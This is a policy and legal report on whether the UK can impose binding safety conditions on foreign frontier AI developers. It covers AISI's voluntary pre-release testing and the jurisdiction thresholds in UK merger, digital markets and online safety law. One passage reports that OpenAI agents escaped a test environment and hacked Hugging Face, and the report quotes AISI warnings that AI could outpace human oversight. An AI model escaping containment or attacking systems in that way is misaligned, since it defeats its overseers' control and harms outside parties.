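# Can Mid-Sized Countries Impose Binding Conditions on Foreign Frontier AI Developers?

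## What the question is and where Britain stands

A few companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most are based in the United States and most of the others in China, but people in nearly every country use their products. If one of these systems turns out to be dangerous, governments elsewhere have to live with decisions made in San Francisco or Hangzhou. This report asks whether one of those governments, acting alone, can use its own law to make a foreign AI company meet safety conditions. The United Kingdom is a good test case because its governing party promised such a law in 2024 but has not yet introduced one. In the meantime, British officials test the companies' models by agreement with them.

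### How a model gets into a country

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A single general-purpose model can draft a letter, write software and look for security holes in a bank's network. In late 2026, the term "frontier developer" clearly covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It may also cover Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese firms, depending on how strictly it is defined.

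Most people use AI models through an app. When someone in Leeds types a question into ChatGPT or Claude, the phone sends it to the developer's computers, which run the model and return an answer. The model never has to be in Britain. The developer can tell roughly where the user is from the internet address, payment card or app store, and can close the service to a whole country.

Businesses more often use a programming interface, or API, which lets their own software send requests to the developer's computers, and they pay by the amount of text. An insurer's customer-service assistant may be an American model under the insurer's name, and the customer may never find out. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent computing power to businesses, also resell access to other companies' models, so a British customer can use a developer's model while holding a contract only with the cloud company.

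Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish their models' weights, the very large file of numbers that makes up a trained model, for anyone to copy, run and alter. The developer has no account to close for people running these copies, and a later order to the developer cannot bring the copies back. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, conceded in an October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, that openly distributed models "make it impossible to be an isolated island". How much this matters depends on how good the free models are. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests models for the UK, compared the hacking ability of open and closed models. It found two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, about level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to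 ten months. A rule that covered only apps, interfaces and clouds would therefore delay access to a given level of hacking ability by perhaps half a year, and by less as the gap narrows.

All of these routes start only after a developer has finished a model and decided to release it, but some risks arise sooner. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute described risks "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". This is a problem for a country whose influence over a company comes from the customers it has there. The country would have to use the terms for selling an app in London to change what engineers do in California. Lawyers call such an effect extraterritorial, meaning that one country's decision changes conduct or assets outside its borders.

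### Asking, contracting and commanding

Some countries have more leverage over foreign AI developers than others. In this report, a mid-sized jurisdiction is a country whose market matters to a global company, but not so much that the company couldn't carry on without it. The UK, South Korea, Canada, Australia and Brazil all fit. Italy fits when it acts alone, but not when it acts through the European Union, whose market is several times larger. Ministers tend to prefer the diplomatic phrase "middle powers". Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that Liz Kendall, as technology secretary, used it in April 2026 to describe Britain, France, Germany and Canada. That phrase covers military strength and alliances, while this report is concerned with the size of a country's market.

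A binding condition is a requirement backed by legal consequences, such as a fine, an order to stop selling or a blocked deal. Much of what news reports call AI regulation is weaker than this.

A government can ask a company to meet conditions, agree them in a contract, or impose them by law. A company that declines a request faces at most embarrassment. A contract can be enforced in court, but it binds only a company that chose to sign, and only for as long as it runs. A hospital trust that buys a chatbot, for example, can require certain tests as a term of the purchase, but it has no say over the chatbot its patients use at home. A requirement set by Parliament or a regulator applies whether or not the company agrees, and a company that ignores it breaks the law.

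An arrangement's form does not always show whether it is binding. AISI's research memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind looks like a contract, but such memoranda do not ordinarily create duties that a court will enforce, so it is closer to a written request. By contrast, a company that wants to buy a rival may offer to sell part of the business as a condition of the merger. The offer is formally voluntary, but the company makes it because the competition authority will otherwise prohibit the purchase. Since refusal has a legal consequence, the merger condition is binding in the sense that matters here.

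### What Britain has to work with

Britain has more of the industry on its soil than most countries of its size. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, although it belongs to Alphabet, Google's American parent company. OpenAI and Anthropic both have London offices. But Britain has no leading developer of its own. The government told the House of Lords in June 2026 that it was putting £1.6 billion into domestic AI, with £500 million going directly to British firms and £1.1 billion to a hardware plan (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That may help to grow an industry, but it does not give ministers a British frontier company they can give orders to.

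The other British asset is expertise in testing. In 2023 the then prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), he came away with the impression that the pace of development surprised even them. That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, he announced the AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Narayan puts its technical staff at over a hundred. Its main work is pre-release testing, in which outsiders examine a company's model before the public can use it.

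AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it has to ask. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes the institute as relying on developers' goodwill, but credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. Ministers told the Lords in June that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations to see Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in advance. A legal power might not work better in every respect, since a company forced to hand over a model could do so late and without the engineers who would help testers understand it.

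But goodwill has not always secured access to models for AISI. Before the 2024 election, a Commons committee found that some developers had not given the institute their models, despite what they had agreed at Bletchley. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the MPs wanted the next government to name them. In September 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, a story AJ Bell relayed in *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Later that month, the White House caused a larger interruption by asking OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House wanted to be sure the systems were secure before the companies shared them with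 partners. Stan (2026) quoted a blunter reason in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*: "Because they're American companies". Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was Anthropic's second such refusal in a month.

The Trump administration dropped the request in October. The interruption lasted 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. No British law prohibited what happened.

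### The law that did not arrive

Labour went into the 2024 general election promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) compares that wording with the government's first King's Speech, the address in which a government announces its planned legislation. In that speech, weeks after the election, the government promised that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". No bill followed. The briefing for *The King's Speech 2026* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), dated 13 May, lists thirty-seven bills, including drafts, and none is an AI bill.

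Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* urged him to keep the 2024 promise, arguing that the dangerous capabilities it had anticipated now existed. Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham's AI Question* had examined his plans and concluded that AI was not a priority for him. The issue became more pressing in July, when several OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. In September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about the incident. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering statutory requirements.

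Narayan has given conflicting public answers. At Labour's conference he argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) cites a lawyer who thought Narayan was overstating the law: a developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil suit from the owners, which is not the same as a ban. A more serious problem is that Narayan's argument covers only models built in Britain. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over the training of an image generator, it accepted by the time of the trial that there was no evidence of training in the UK, and it abandoned that part of its claim. Even a watertight ban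 on building frontier models in Britain would not stop people there from using models built abroad through apps, interfaces, cloud services and downloads.

In a speech on 12 October, Narayan said "We will legislate wherever necessary". That afternoon, AISI published its paper on best practice, in which it said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". The two statements are compatible, since AISI is not a regulator, but neither placed a new legal duty on developers. A month later, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Commons business committee listed the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements.

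### The letter of 29 November

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, then gave their own assessment in a four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham read two passages from it to a committee of MPs the next day. Liam Byrne, one of the MPs, posted the transcript as *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

The first passage concerns AI companies' use of AI to build their next models. De Zoete and Burnikell see evidence that this is speeding up development. They call it "highly uncertain" how far this will go, including whether AI could come to build more capable AI with no human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement. In the second passage, they conclude that unless something changes, AI could gain new abilities faster than people learn to "oversee and control" it, though they are "highly uncertain" about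 this too. A further line, which The Straits Times quoted in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), is about existing safety techniques: there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". The newspaper also attributed to AISI the remark that self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript, those words are Burnham's own gloss, and they are much more confident than the passage he had just read out.

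The letter comes from people who run a body that has seen several of these models before their public release. They have no product to sell, but they do need funding for their testing institute, and the government's latest Budget put a further £500 million into frontier testing and cyber defence. The letter makes a modest claim about what could happen and qualifies it twice. It does not establish that any company has lost control of a model, but it does give ministers a reason to want a say over how developers build and test models, as well as over what they sell.

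According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham "has asked the AI companies to be transparent and responsible", and he offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He told the MPs that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories, and he wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI next year. The only legislation in the announcement was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which will require firms to report serious attacks within 24 hours or risk fines. This requirement is binding, but it applies to essential services, data centres and managed IT providers, and building a frontier model does not by itself make a company one of these.

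### A question one can test

The question here is whether a legal requirement in Britain would make a developer do something it would otherwise not do. The broader question of whether Britain can regulate AI is too loose to answer, because the answer depends on what counts as regulation.

If a company already tests its models for help with biological weapons, a statute requiring those tests changes nothing yet, though it may matter later if the company is tempted to stop. The law also has no effect when a company changes course because of a newspaper story, a worried customer or a telephone call from its own government. AISI's early access to Mythos and Fable was useful, but it did not result from a binding condition, since no law required it. If Parliament had made pre-release testing compulsory before September 2026, the White House's request would have been a real trial of the law, because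 OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to choose between their own government's wishes and a British statute.

A company could also comply by no longer offering the model in Britain, while continuing to build it as before. That might be an acceptable result for a condition on how an app treats its British users, but it would do almost nothing about the risks in AISI's letter, which arise in the laboratory.

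## What connection with a country gives it jurisdiction

A company has to choose between complying and leaving only if the law applies to it. British courts generally presume that Parliament legislates for the United Kingdom, and foreign governments object when a law reaches people who have nothing to do with the country that made it. A statute aimed at companies abroad therefore usually sets a jurisdictional threshold, the minimum connection with a country that puts a company, or a deal between companies, under that country's law. Meeting the threshold only allows an authority to begin a case. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, still has to find harm to competition before it can block a merger.

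### What a law can count

Revenue is the easiest connection to check. Companies already report it to auditors and tax authorities, and a minimum threshold exempts small firms. But it is a poor guide to how widely a free product is used, since a chatbot with millions of non-paying users may earn almost nothing in a country. A multinational also has some choice over which subsidiary records a sale, and a start-up may have an important model but no sales.

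Share of supply is the fraction of some product or service in the country that one company provides. A test based on it can give a country jurisdiction over a company that dominates a small but important market, whatever its revenue. But the result is uncertain, because somebody has to decide which products to count together. The same developer could have 40% of consumer chatbots, 10% of office software that drafts text and 1% of all software.

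Counting users suits free apps better. But the developer holds the figures, and they are clearest for its own app. When an insurer's customers talk to an American model branded with the insurer's name, the law has to specify whether they count as users of the insurer's service, the model, or both.

A local office gives a regulator people to question and property that a court could seize, but it is also the connection that a company can most easily avoid. A rule that applied only to developers with a UK office would not cover a Chinese company that publishes its model weights from Hangzhou, and it would give OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to move their UK staff to Dublin.

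A law can also apply to anyone who places a product on the market. The European Union's AI Act covers companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are established. This includes models offered through apps, programming interfaces, cloud resale and most downloads, and nobody has to measure revenue first. But without a minimum size, the law also covers firms too small to matter, so lawmakers have to add exemptions or a second threshold. Many laws combine several connections. South Korea, for example, uses both revenue and user numbers to decide which foreign AI companies must appoint a local representative.

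### The British figures

Under the merger rules in Britain's Enterprise Act 2002, companies do not have to tell the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) about a deal, but the CMA can investigate any deal that meets one of the tests in section 23. The current figures in those tests date from 1 January 2025.

The turnover test depends only on the UK turnover of the business changing hands, which must exceed £100 million, up from £70 million before 2025.

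The share-of-supply test applies when the merging businesses together supply, or buy, at least a quarter of the goods or services of some description in the UK or a substantial part of it. The merger must create that share or add to it. Since 2025, one of the businesses, which can be the acquirer, must also have UK turnover above £10 million. The CMA chooses how to describe the goods or services and how to measure the share, which it can do by value, cost, price, quantity, capacity, number of workers or "some other criterion, of whatever nature".

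Parliament added a hybrid test in 2025, mainly for large acquirers. One business must already supply or buy at least 33% of some type of goods or services in the UK and have UK turnover above £350 million. The other need only be incorporated under UK law, carry on some activity in the UK, or supply goods or services to someone there. The two businesses need not overlap. Chambers' *Merger Control 2025* (2025) suggests that the test was aimed at "killer acquisitions", in which an established company buys a small one that might have grown into a rival, and at deals between companies that do not compete directly.

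A company that makes no acquisitions can still come under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The Act lets the CMA designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity and then impose conduct requirements, which are ongoing rules for how it runs that activity. To be designated, a company must have turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. Both figures cover the whole corporate group, so Google DeepMind counts as part of Alphabet. The CMA uses turnover from the latest twelve months it can estimate, or from the twelve months before that if it was higher, so one bad year does not exempt a company. Ministers can change both thresholds by regulations, if Parliament approves them.

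Designation depends on more than revenue. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA must first investigate and find that the activity has a link with the UK, and that the company has "substantial and entrenched market power" and a position of strategic significance in that activity. The link exists if the activity has a significant number of UK users or if the company does business in the UK in relation to it. When the CMA designated Google's general search business in October 2025, it left the Gemini assistant out.

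The Online Safety Act 2023 requires the loosest connection. An online service has links with the UK if it has a significant number of UK users, a number the Act does not specify, or if UK users are one of its target markets. A service that meets neither test still qualifies if people in the UK can use it and there are reasonable grounds to believe that its content poses a material risk of significant harm to them. A foreign website with no income, staff or advertising in the UK can therefore qualify.

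In July 2026 the Online Safety Act's jurisdiction test covered only search services and "user-to-user" services, on which people encounter what other users post. A separate provision covered certain pornography sites. A chatbot that only holds private conversations with individual users is neither a search service nor a user-to-user service, but one that searches the web or lets users share what they make with it may be.

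### Sixty-two tickets

The leading case on how slight a British connection can be concerns airline booking software. Sabre, a Texas company, runs a system through which travel agents book flights. In November 2018 it agreed to buy Farelogix, a Miami company whose software helped airlines reach travel agents without such systems, for about $360 million. Farelogix had worldwide turnover of about £31 million that year and no material turnover in the UK, so the deal failed the turnover test and the CMA relied on share of supply instead.

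The Competition Appeal Tribunal, which reviews CMA decisions, went through the CMA's reasoning in *Sabre Corporation v Competition and Markets Authority* (2021). The CMA first described a service broad enough to include both Sabre and Farelogix, namely computer systems that airlines use to give travel agents the information they need to make bookings. Measured by revenue from UK airlines, Sabre supplied between 30% and 40% of that service. Since Sabre was already above the one-quarter threshold, any addition from Farelogix would be enough.

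Farelogix had one British customer, British Airways. The airline had signed an agreement that let American Airlines use Farelogix's software to sell journeys that included a British Airways flight. In 2018, there were 62 such bookings. American Airlines paid Farelogix a fee on each ticket, and told the CMA that the fee was meant to cover the British Airways leg too. Farelogix also had a contractual right to charge British Airways, but had never billed it because the sums were too small to be worth collecting. The CMA counted both the fee from American Airlines and the uncollected one as value that Farelogix gained from supplying a UK airline.

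The CMA prohibited the merger in April 2020, and the companies abandoned it three weeks later. Sabre took the case to the tribunal anyway, and by the time of the hearing it was contesting only jurisdiction. It lost in May 2021.

The tribunal held that the addition to Sabre's share needed some numerical value but had no minimum size. It accepted a fee that Farelogix could have billed as a fair measure of that value, though it wrote that it had "not found this issue easy to resolve". It considered it irrelevant that one American company had paid another in the United States, because what mattered was which service the payment was for. The tribunal also declined to apply any further test of comity, the respect that courts show for other countries' authority, because it thought Parliament had already addressed territorial limits by requiring a supply in the UK.

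The standard of review mattered as much as the facts. The Competition Appeal Tribunal treated the choice of service and measure as a matter for the CMA's judgment, so it considered whether the CMA had acted irrationally. Irrationality is much harder for a company to prove than an ordinary mistake.

The law firm Bristows noted in *Team CMA* (2021) that the CMA's intervention was enough to end the merger, even though the American authorities' challenge had collapsed and the EU had never reviewed the deal. Bristows saw no material link between the deal and the UK. That is fair of Farelogix, but the buyer, Sabre, had a large British business and accounted for the entire quarter share. The judgment does not support CMA jurisdiction over a merger between two foreign companies that both sell almost nothing in Britain.

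The £10 million UK turnover floor that Parliament added in 2025 would probably not have changed the result, because either business can meet it. Sabre's UK turnover is confidential, but it very likely exceeded £10 million, since the company had worldwide turnover of about £2.8 billion and a third of the British trade. The CMA has since used the share-of-supply test on another deal between two American companies, the picture agencies Getty Images and Shutterstock.

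For AI, the most useful part of the judgment may be its treatment of where payment is made. A British business that uses an American model often pays a cloud company, which then pays the developer in the United States. Under the tribunal's reasoning, the CMA could still count that payment towards the developer's supply in Britain.

### When a partnership counts as a merger

Frontier developers seldom buy each other. More often, they take investment from the large cloud companies that supply their computing power. The CMA can review such a partnership only if the two businesses have "ceased to be distinct", meaning one has gained some control over the other. The UK business department's consultation paper *Refining Our Competition Regime* (2026) describes three levels of control. Legal control typically means holding more than half the votes, and de facto control means being able to direct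 a company's policy in practice. The lowest level is material influence over that policy. The law firm Willkie says that, as a general rule, a stake of 25% or more gives material influence, as does a smaller stake with a board seat. Many other countries require "decisive influence", which is harder to show.

A deal can therefore fall outside the rules because the businesses are too small in Britain or because the investor has too little control. The CMA reviewed four AI deals under the pre-2025 figures, and they include examples of both.

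In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the American start-up Inflection, along with most of its staff, and paid to license its technology. Although Microsoft did not take over the company, the CMA treated the deal as a merger because the team, its know-how and the licence amounted to a business that had moved to Microsoft. The CMA also found that the deal met the share-of-supply test. It cleared the deal in September 2024 because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.

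Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic fell outside UK merger rules because Anthropic's UK turnover was below the £70 million then required and the two companies did not together account for a quarter of any relevant supply. The Competition and Markets Authority therefore did not need to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic.

In November 2024, the CMA decided that it lacked jurisdiction over Google's investment in Anthropic because Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic's commercial policy. Google's shares carried no votes, and Anthropic remained free to buy computing power elsewhere.

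The CMA's review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI took the longest, from December 2023 to March 2025. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had held material influence since 2019, so it had to decide whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control, which would have counted as a new merger. It found that Microsoft had not, partly because OpenAI had come to rely less on it for computing power. One of the industry's most important partnerships avoided a merger investigation because Microsoft's influence began years earlier, when few people had heard of OpenAI.

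The CMA might have jurisdiction over the Amazon deal if it happened today. Amazon's UK turnover is many times £350 million, and the CMA could probably find some service, such as online marketplaces, of which Amazon supplies a third. Anthropic's London office would provide the UK link that the hybrid test also requires. The remaining question would be whether Amazon had gained material influence over Anthropic. The hybrid test would not have given the CMA jurisdiction over Google's investment or the OpenAI partnership, because those cases lacked a change of control.

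### The proposals to narrow the merger tests

From 20 January to 31 March 2026, the UK government consulted on changes to the share of supply and material influence tests used by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Its consultation paper called the CMA's jurisdiction tests too open, because businesses could find it hard to tell whether the CMA could review a deal. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb, in its *CGSH response to DBT competition reform consultation*, agreed with the direction of the proposals but thought they did not go far enough. It argued that the CMA had stretched its tests to cover deals with minimal connection to the UK, and that business had lost confidence as a result.

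For share of supply, the government proposed to delete the words "some other criterion, of whatever nature". The CMA would have to use value, cost, price, quantity, capacity or number of workers, in the hybrid test as well. For material influence and de facto control, the UK Government proposed a closed list of factors:

- shareholdings or voting rights, for example of at least 15%, or a smaller holding combined with other factors
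- seats on the board, or the right to appoint to it
- special voting rights or vetoes over strategic decisions
- access to confidential strategic information
- commercial, financial or consultancy arrangements

Ministers could amend either list later. They would also keep the existing, looser tests for intervening in mergers on public-interest grounds, which cover media plurality, financial stability and public health emergencies.

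These changes would do little to reduce the CMA's reach over AI companies. The CMA measured Farelogix's contribution by value, which stays on the list. Its jurisdiction in that case depended mostly on its freedom to describe the service, which the government did not propose to take away. The item on commercial and financial arrangements is broad enough to include a cloud computing contract, so the ties between developers and their investors would still count as evidence.

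Several law firms also saw the proposed changes to the CMA's jurisdiction as modest. Slaughter and May's *Response to DBT consultation on refining the UK competition regime* describes them as only codifying current practice. According to Paul, Weiss' *UK Government Consults on Sweeping Reforms to the Mergers and Markets Regimes*, the CMA has always managed to find jurisdiction when it had a competition concern, and there is little sign that this would change. Linklaters' *Government proposes amends to UK competition regime* calls the proposals much more modest than the bright-line tests that other countries use. In its *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation* response, the CMA supported the vast majority of the wider package, which suggests that it did not expect a serious loss of power.

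The reform is not yet law. In May, the UK Government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026) announced a Competition Reform Bill that would clarify the jurisdiction tests, with details to follow from the consultation. The government had not published its formal response by then, according to *Pushing ahead* by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. At the end of October, officials were still analysing the feedback, according to the UK Government's *Refining our competition regime* page. Until Parliament amends section 23, the figures from 2025 apply.

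### One developer, two routes

A hypothetical American developer has yearly revenue of £40 billion, including £1.4 billion from the UK, where it has 12 million monthly users and an office in London. If all chatbots together have 30 million monthly user accounts in the UK, this developer has 40% of them. It sells its chatbot to the British public and may also want to buy a small British start-up with no revenue.

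| Test | What it requires | Selling the chatbot | Buying the start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger: turnover | Target's UK turnover above £100m | No deal to review | Fails, at £0 |
| Merger: share of supply | At least 25%, with an addition, and one business above £10m in the UK | No deal to review | Passes if the start-up adds a measurable amount |
| Merger: hybrid | At least 33%, UK turnover above £350m, and a UK link for the other business | No deal to review | Passes |
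| Strategic market status | Above £25bn worldwide or £1bn in the UK, plus entrenched market power and strategic significance | Passes on revenue; the rest is open | Does not depend on the purchase |
| Online Safety Act | Significant UK users, a UK target market, or a risk of serious harm | Has the link; the type of service is open | Does not depend on the purchase |

As a seller, the developer exceeds both revenue thresholds for strategic market status. It would still meet the revenue test if its UK revenue halved to £700 million, because its £40 billion worldwide is enough by itself. A rival with £20 billion worldwide and £900 million in the UK would not meet the test, even if its model were more dangerous. The thresholds measure commercial success, which is a sensible basis for competition law but a rough one for safety regulation.

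Market power would be harder to establish. The CMA would have to show that the developer's position is likely to last. The developer would argue that people can switch chatbots in a minute and that the leading model changes every few months. The CMA could answer that switching is harder for users with stored conversations and for businesses that have built software on the model.

Twelve million people must be a significant number of users on any sensible reading of the Online Safety Act, but the Act would apply only to the parts of the product that work as a search engine or let users see each other's content. The developer still has more than enough connection with Britain, and a future AI bill could use any of these links to impose a duty to test models for safety.

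Whether the CMA has jurisdiction over the purchase of the start-up depends on whether the start-up has users and whether the CMA counts them instead of revenue. If the start-up has released a free trial app with 20,000 monthly users, the developer's share of users would rise from 40% to about 40.07%. On the reasoning in Sabre, that increase would be enough to meet the test. If the CMA measured the share by revenue, the start-up would add nothing and the deal would fail the test. The proposed closed list would still let the CMA count users, since they are a quantity.

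If the start-up has released nothing, it cannot add to the developer's share of supply. The CMA could look at what the two companies buy, such as computing power, but a developer whose data centres are in the United States may not account for a quarter of any British purchases. The hybrid test would still give the CMA jurisdiction over the deal, because the developer has a 40% share and £1.4 billion of UK turnover, and the start-up is a British company.

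The result changes if the market is larger. With 50 million user accounts, the developer's 12 million would be a 24% share. That is too low for the hybrid test, and the start-up would need 500,000 users to bring the combined share to 25%. The CMA could still try a narrower description, such as paid chatbots or chatbots that write software, in which the developer's share is higher.

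## How merger remedies have bound foreign companies

Sabre and Farelogix abandoned their merger because of a British decision. Since then the CMA has changed, stopped or reversed other deals between American companies, and these cases are the best evidence of what a mid-sized country can make a foreign company do. A regulator that can delay a purchase has considerable leverage because the buyer usually has lenders to satisfy and a contract that will expire, whereas a company that sells a chatbot in Britain can carry on until somebody stops it.

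### From a finding to an order

A merger investigation has up to two phases. In phase 1, CMA officials have 40 working days to decide whether there is a realistic prospect that the deal will substantially lessen competition in a UK market. If they think there is, the companies can offer a remedy straight away. If the CMA turns the offer down, the case moves to phase 2, where a group drawn from an independent panel has up to 32 weeks to decide whether the deal is more likely than not to harm competition.

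If the group finds harm, the CMA must by law remedy it. Under the Enterprise Act, it must aim for "as comprehensive a solution as is reasonable and practicable". The CMA considers only remedies it is highly confident will work, and picks the least costly of them. It may therefore reject a cheap remedy that would probably work in favour of an expensive one that almost certainly would.

Structural remedies change who owns what. The CMA can block a deal, make the companies sell part of one business before they merge, or make a buyer sell what it has already bought. Behavioural remedies are promises about how a company will act, such as capping its prices, and somebody has to check for years that the company keeps them. The CMA has traditionally preferred structural remedies because a sale needs monitoring only until it is complete.

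The CMA has 12 weeks after its final report to put the remedy into legal form, or 18 if there are special reasons. The companies can offer undertakings, which bind them once the CMA accepts, or the CMA can impose an order. If a company disobeys either one, the CMA can fine it or ask a court for an injunction. A company that has to sell a business pays for a trustee to monitor the sale and normally cannot buy the business back for ten years.

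These remedies would not help if the companies had already combined their staff, contracts and software by the time the CMA decided. During phase 2 of a planned merger, the Act bars the buyer from acquiring the target's shares without the CMA's consent. Since notification is voluntary, some deals close before the CMA has looked at them. The CMA can then order the buyer to run the new business separately, and a buyer that breaks the order risks a fine of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover.

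An order can cover what a company does abroad only if the company is incorporated in the UK or carries on business there. The Court of Appeal read the second condition broadly in 2014, after the CMA's predecessor had blocked a purchase by the Dutch paint maker Akzo Nobel. The parent company argued that only its subsidiaries did business in Britain, but the court held that the parent did too, because it was closely involved in running them.

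### A British harm and a worldwide sale

Getty Images, based in Seattle, agreed on 6 January 2025 to buy Shutterstock, based in New York. Both license photographs and videos, and each had worldwide turnover of about £750 million in 2025. Shutterstock's shareholders were to receive about £245 million in cash and 319.4 million Getty shares, together worth roughly $1 billion. The $3.7 billion figure in news reports was the expected value of the combined company, including its debts.

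The CMA had jurisdiction because Getty Images and Shutterstock together supplied more than a quarter of the UK's editorial pictures. The CMA's final report, *Anticipated acquisition by Getty Images Holdings, Inc. of Shutterstock, Inc* (2026), distinguishes these from stock pictures. Editorial pictures show news, sport and celebrities, and include archives. Stock pictures are ready-made images for advertisements and websites, and companies buy and sell them worldwide.

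In phase 1 the CMA was concerned about both stock and editorial pictures. It dropped the stock concern in phase 2, partly because Adobe was a strong competitor and customers were turning to AI image generators. Its concern about editorial pictures remained. Getty already led the UK market, and the CMA estimated the merged company's share of UK revenue at between 50% and 80%, depending on how it counted. Apart from Shutterstock, Getty's main rivals were three news agencies. The CMA expected the merger to leave British newspapers and broadcasters with less choice and perhaps higher prices.

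The US Department of Justice finished its review on 23 February 2026, four days after the CMA's interim findings, and Shutterstock (2026) announced that the waiting period had expired "without conditions". Getty and Shutterstock told the CMA that every other authority that investigated the merger had also cleared it unconditionally. The CMA called this irrelevant because none of those authorities had considered editorial pictures in the UK.

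The companies also argued that a sale was disproportionate because British editorial pictures were a tiny part of Shutterstock's revenue. The CMA rejected that too, reasoning that if it counted a company's business elsewhere, British customers would have less protection against a large multinational than against a small firm doing the same harm. The same reasoning would apply to any global company for which Britain is a minor market.

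Yet the CMA required Shutterstock to sell its entire global editorial business. A British newspaper wants pictures from Los Angeles and Cannes as well as from Leeds, and it gets them from one worldwide library. The photographers' contracts and the websites also serve customers in many countries. A buyer that received only the British customers would have had little to sell them. The CMA generally looks for the smallest business that can compete on its own, which in this case was global.

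The sale covered three brands. The largest was Shutterstock Editorial, formerly the British agency Rex Features, with about 100 million images and videos and an archive of 15 million more. The other two, Splash and Backgrid, sell celebrity pictures. Shutterstock would have kept its own name, its main website and Pond5, a video library with very little British editorial revenue. The CMA allowed the brands to go to different buyers to make the sale easier.

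### The offers and the warning

The companies themselves had proposed this sale of the whole editorial business in October 2025, at the end of phase 1. According to Slaughter and May's *Getty/Shutterstock receives conditional clearance from the CMA* (2026), they also offered price caps and commitments on product range for British stock customers. The CMA thought the package did not resolve its concern about stock pictures, so it sent the case to phase 2 on 3 November.

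On 10 February 2026 the companies submitted a draft that again included the whole editorial sale, although Getty said its board had not yet approved it. Within two weeks, the CMA had provisionally dropped its concern about stock content and the US authorities had cleared the deal. On 5 March the companies made a much smaller formal offer, to sell only Splash and Backgrid. These agencies specialise partly in paparazzi pictures of a kind that Getty does not supply, so selling them would have removed the less important part of the overlap. The CMA asked customers, competitors and content suppliers about the offer, and none of them thought it would be enough.

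In November 2025, shortly after the case went to phase 2, Getty's chief executive, Craig Peters, gave the Financial Times a warning. UKTN's *Getty could ditch UK if regulators block Shutterstock takeover* quoted him as saying that "there are pieces of this business that potentially exit" and that some investments would not happen. Despite the headline, he was describing the closure of some British activities, not a complete departure from the country. He also complained about the expense of fighting over "a very small portion of businesses in the UK".

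The CMA still objected to the editorial overlap. On 15 May 2026 it concluded that the merger could go ahead if Shutterstock sold its whole editorial business to one or more buyers the CMA approved. The timetable in the CMA's *Getty Images / Shutterstock merger inquiry* shows that it published draft undertakings for comment on 10 June. Shutterstock had already started looking for buyers.

Getty's board voted unanimously on 30 June to stop the sale process and to end the merger agreement once its final deadline passed on 6 July. Getty Images' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing to the American financial regulator, explains that the CMA had made its clearance conditional on the editorial sale, and that Getty was "not required to accept that condition" under its contract with Shutterstock. Getty sent the formal termination notice on 7 July.

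The filing does not mention closing anything in Britain. Peters's warning applied only if the CMA blocked the deal, and the CMA had technically cleared it, so Getty never had to show whether he meant it. In October Getty filed for bankruptcy protection in the United States, which lets a company keep trading while it reorganises its debts. It will be hard to show that the CMA caused any British cuts Getty makes now.

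### Whether the condition caused the collapse

The CMA's condition was probably necessary for Getty to walk away from the merger. No other competition authority was blocking it, and a buyer cannot normally abandon a signed merger just because it has changed its mind. If the CMA had cleared the merger unconditionally, Getty would have needed some other ground for refusing to complete it.

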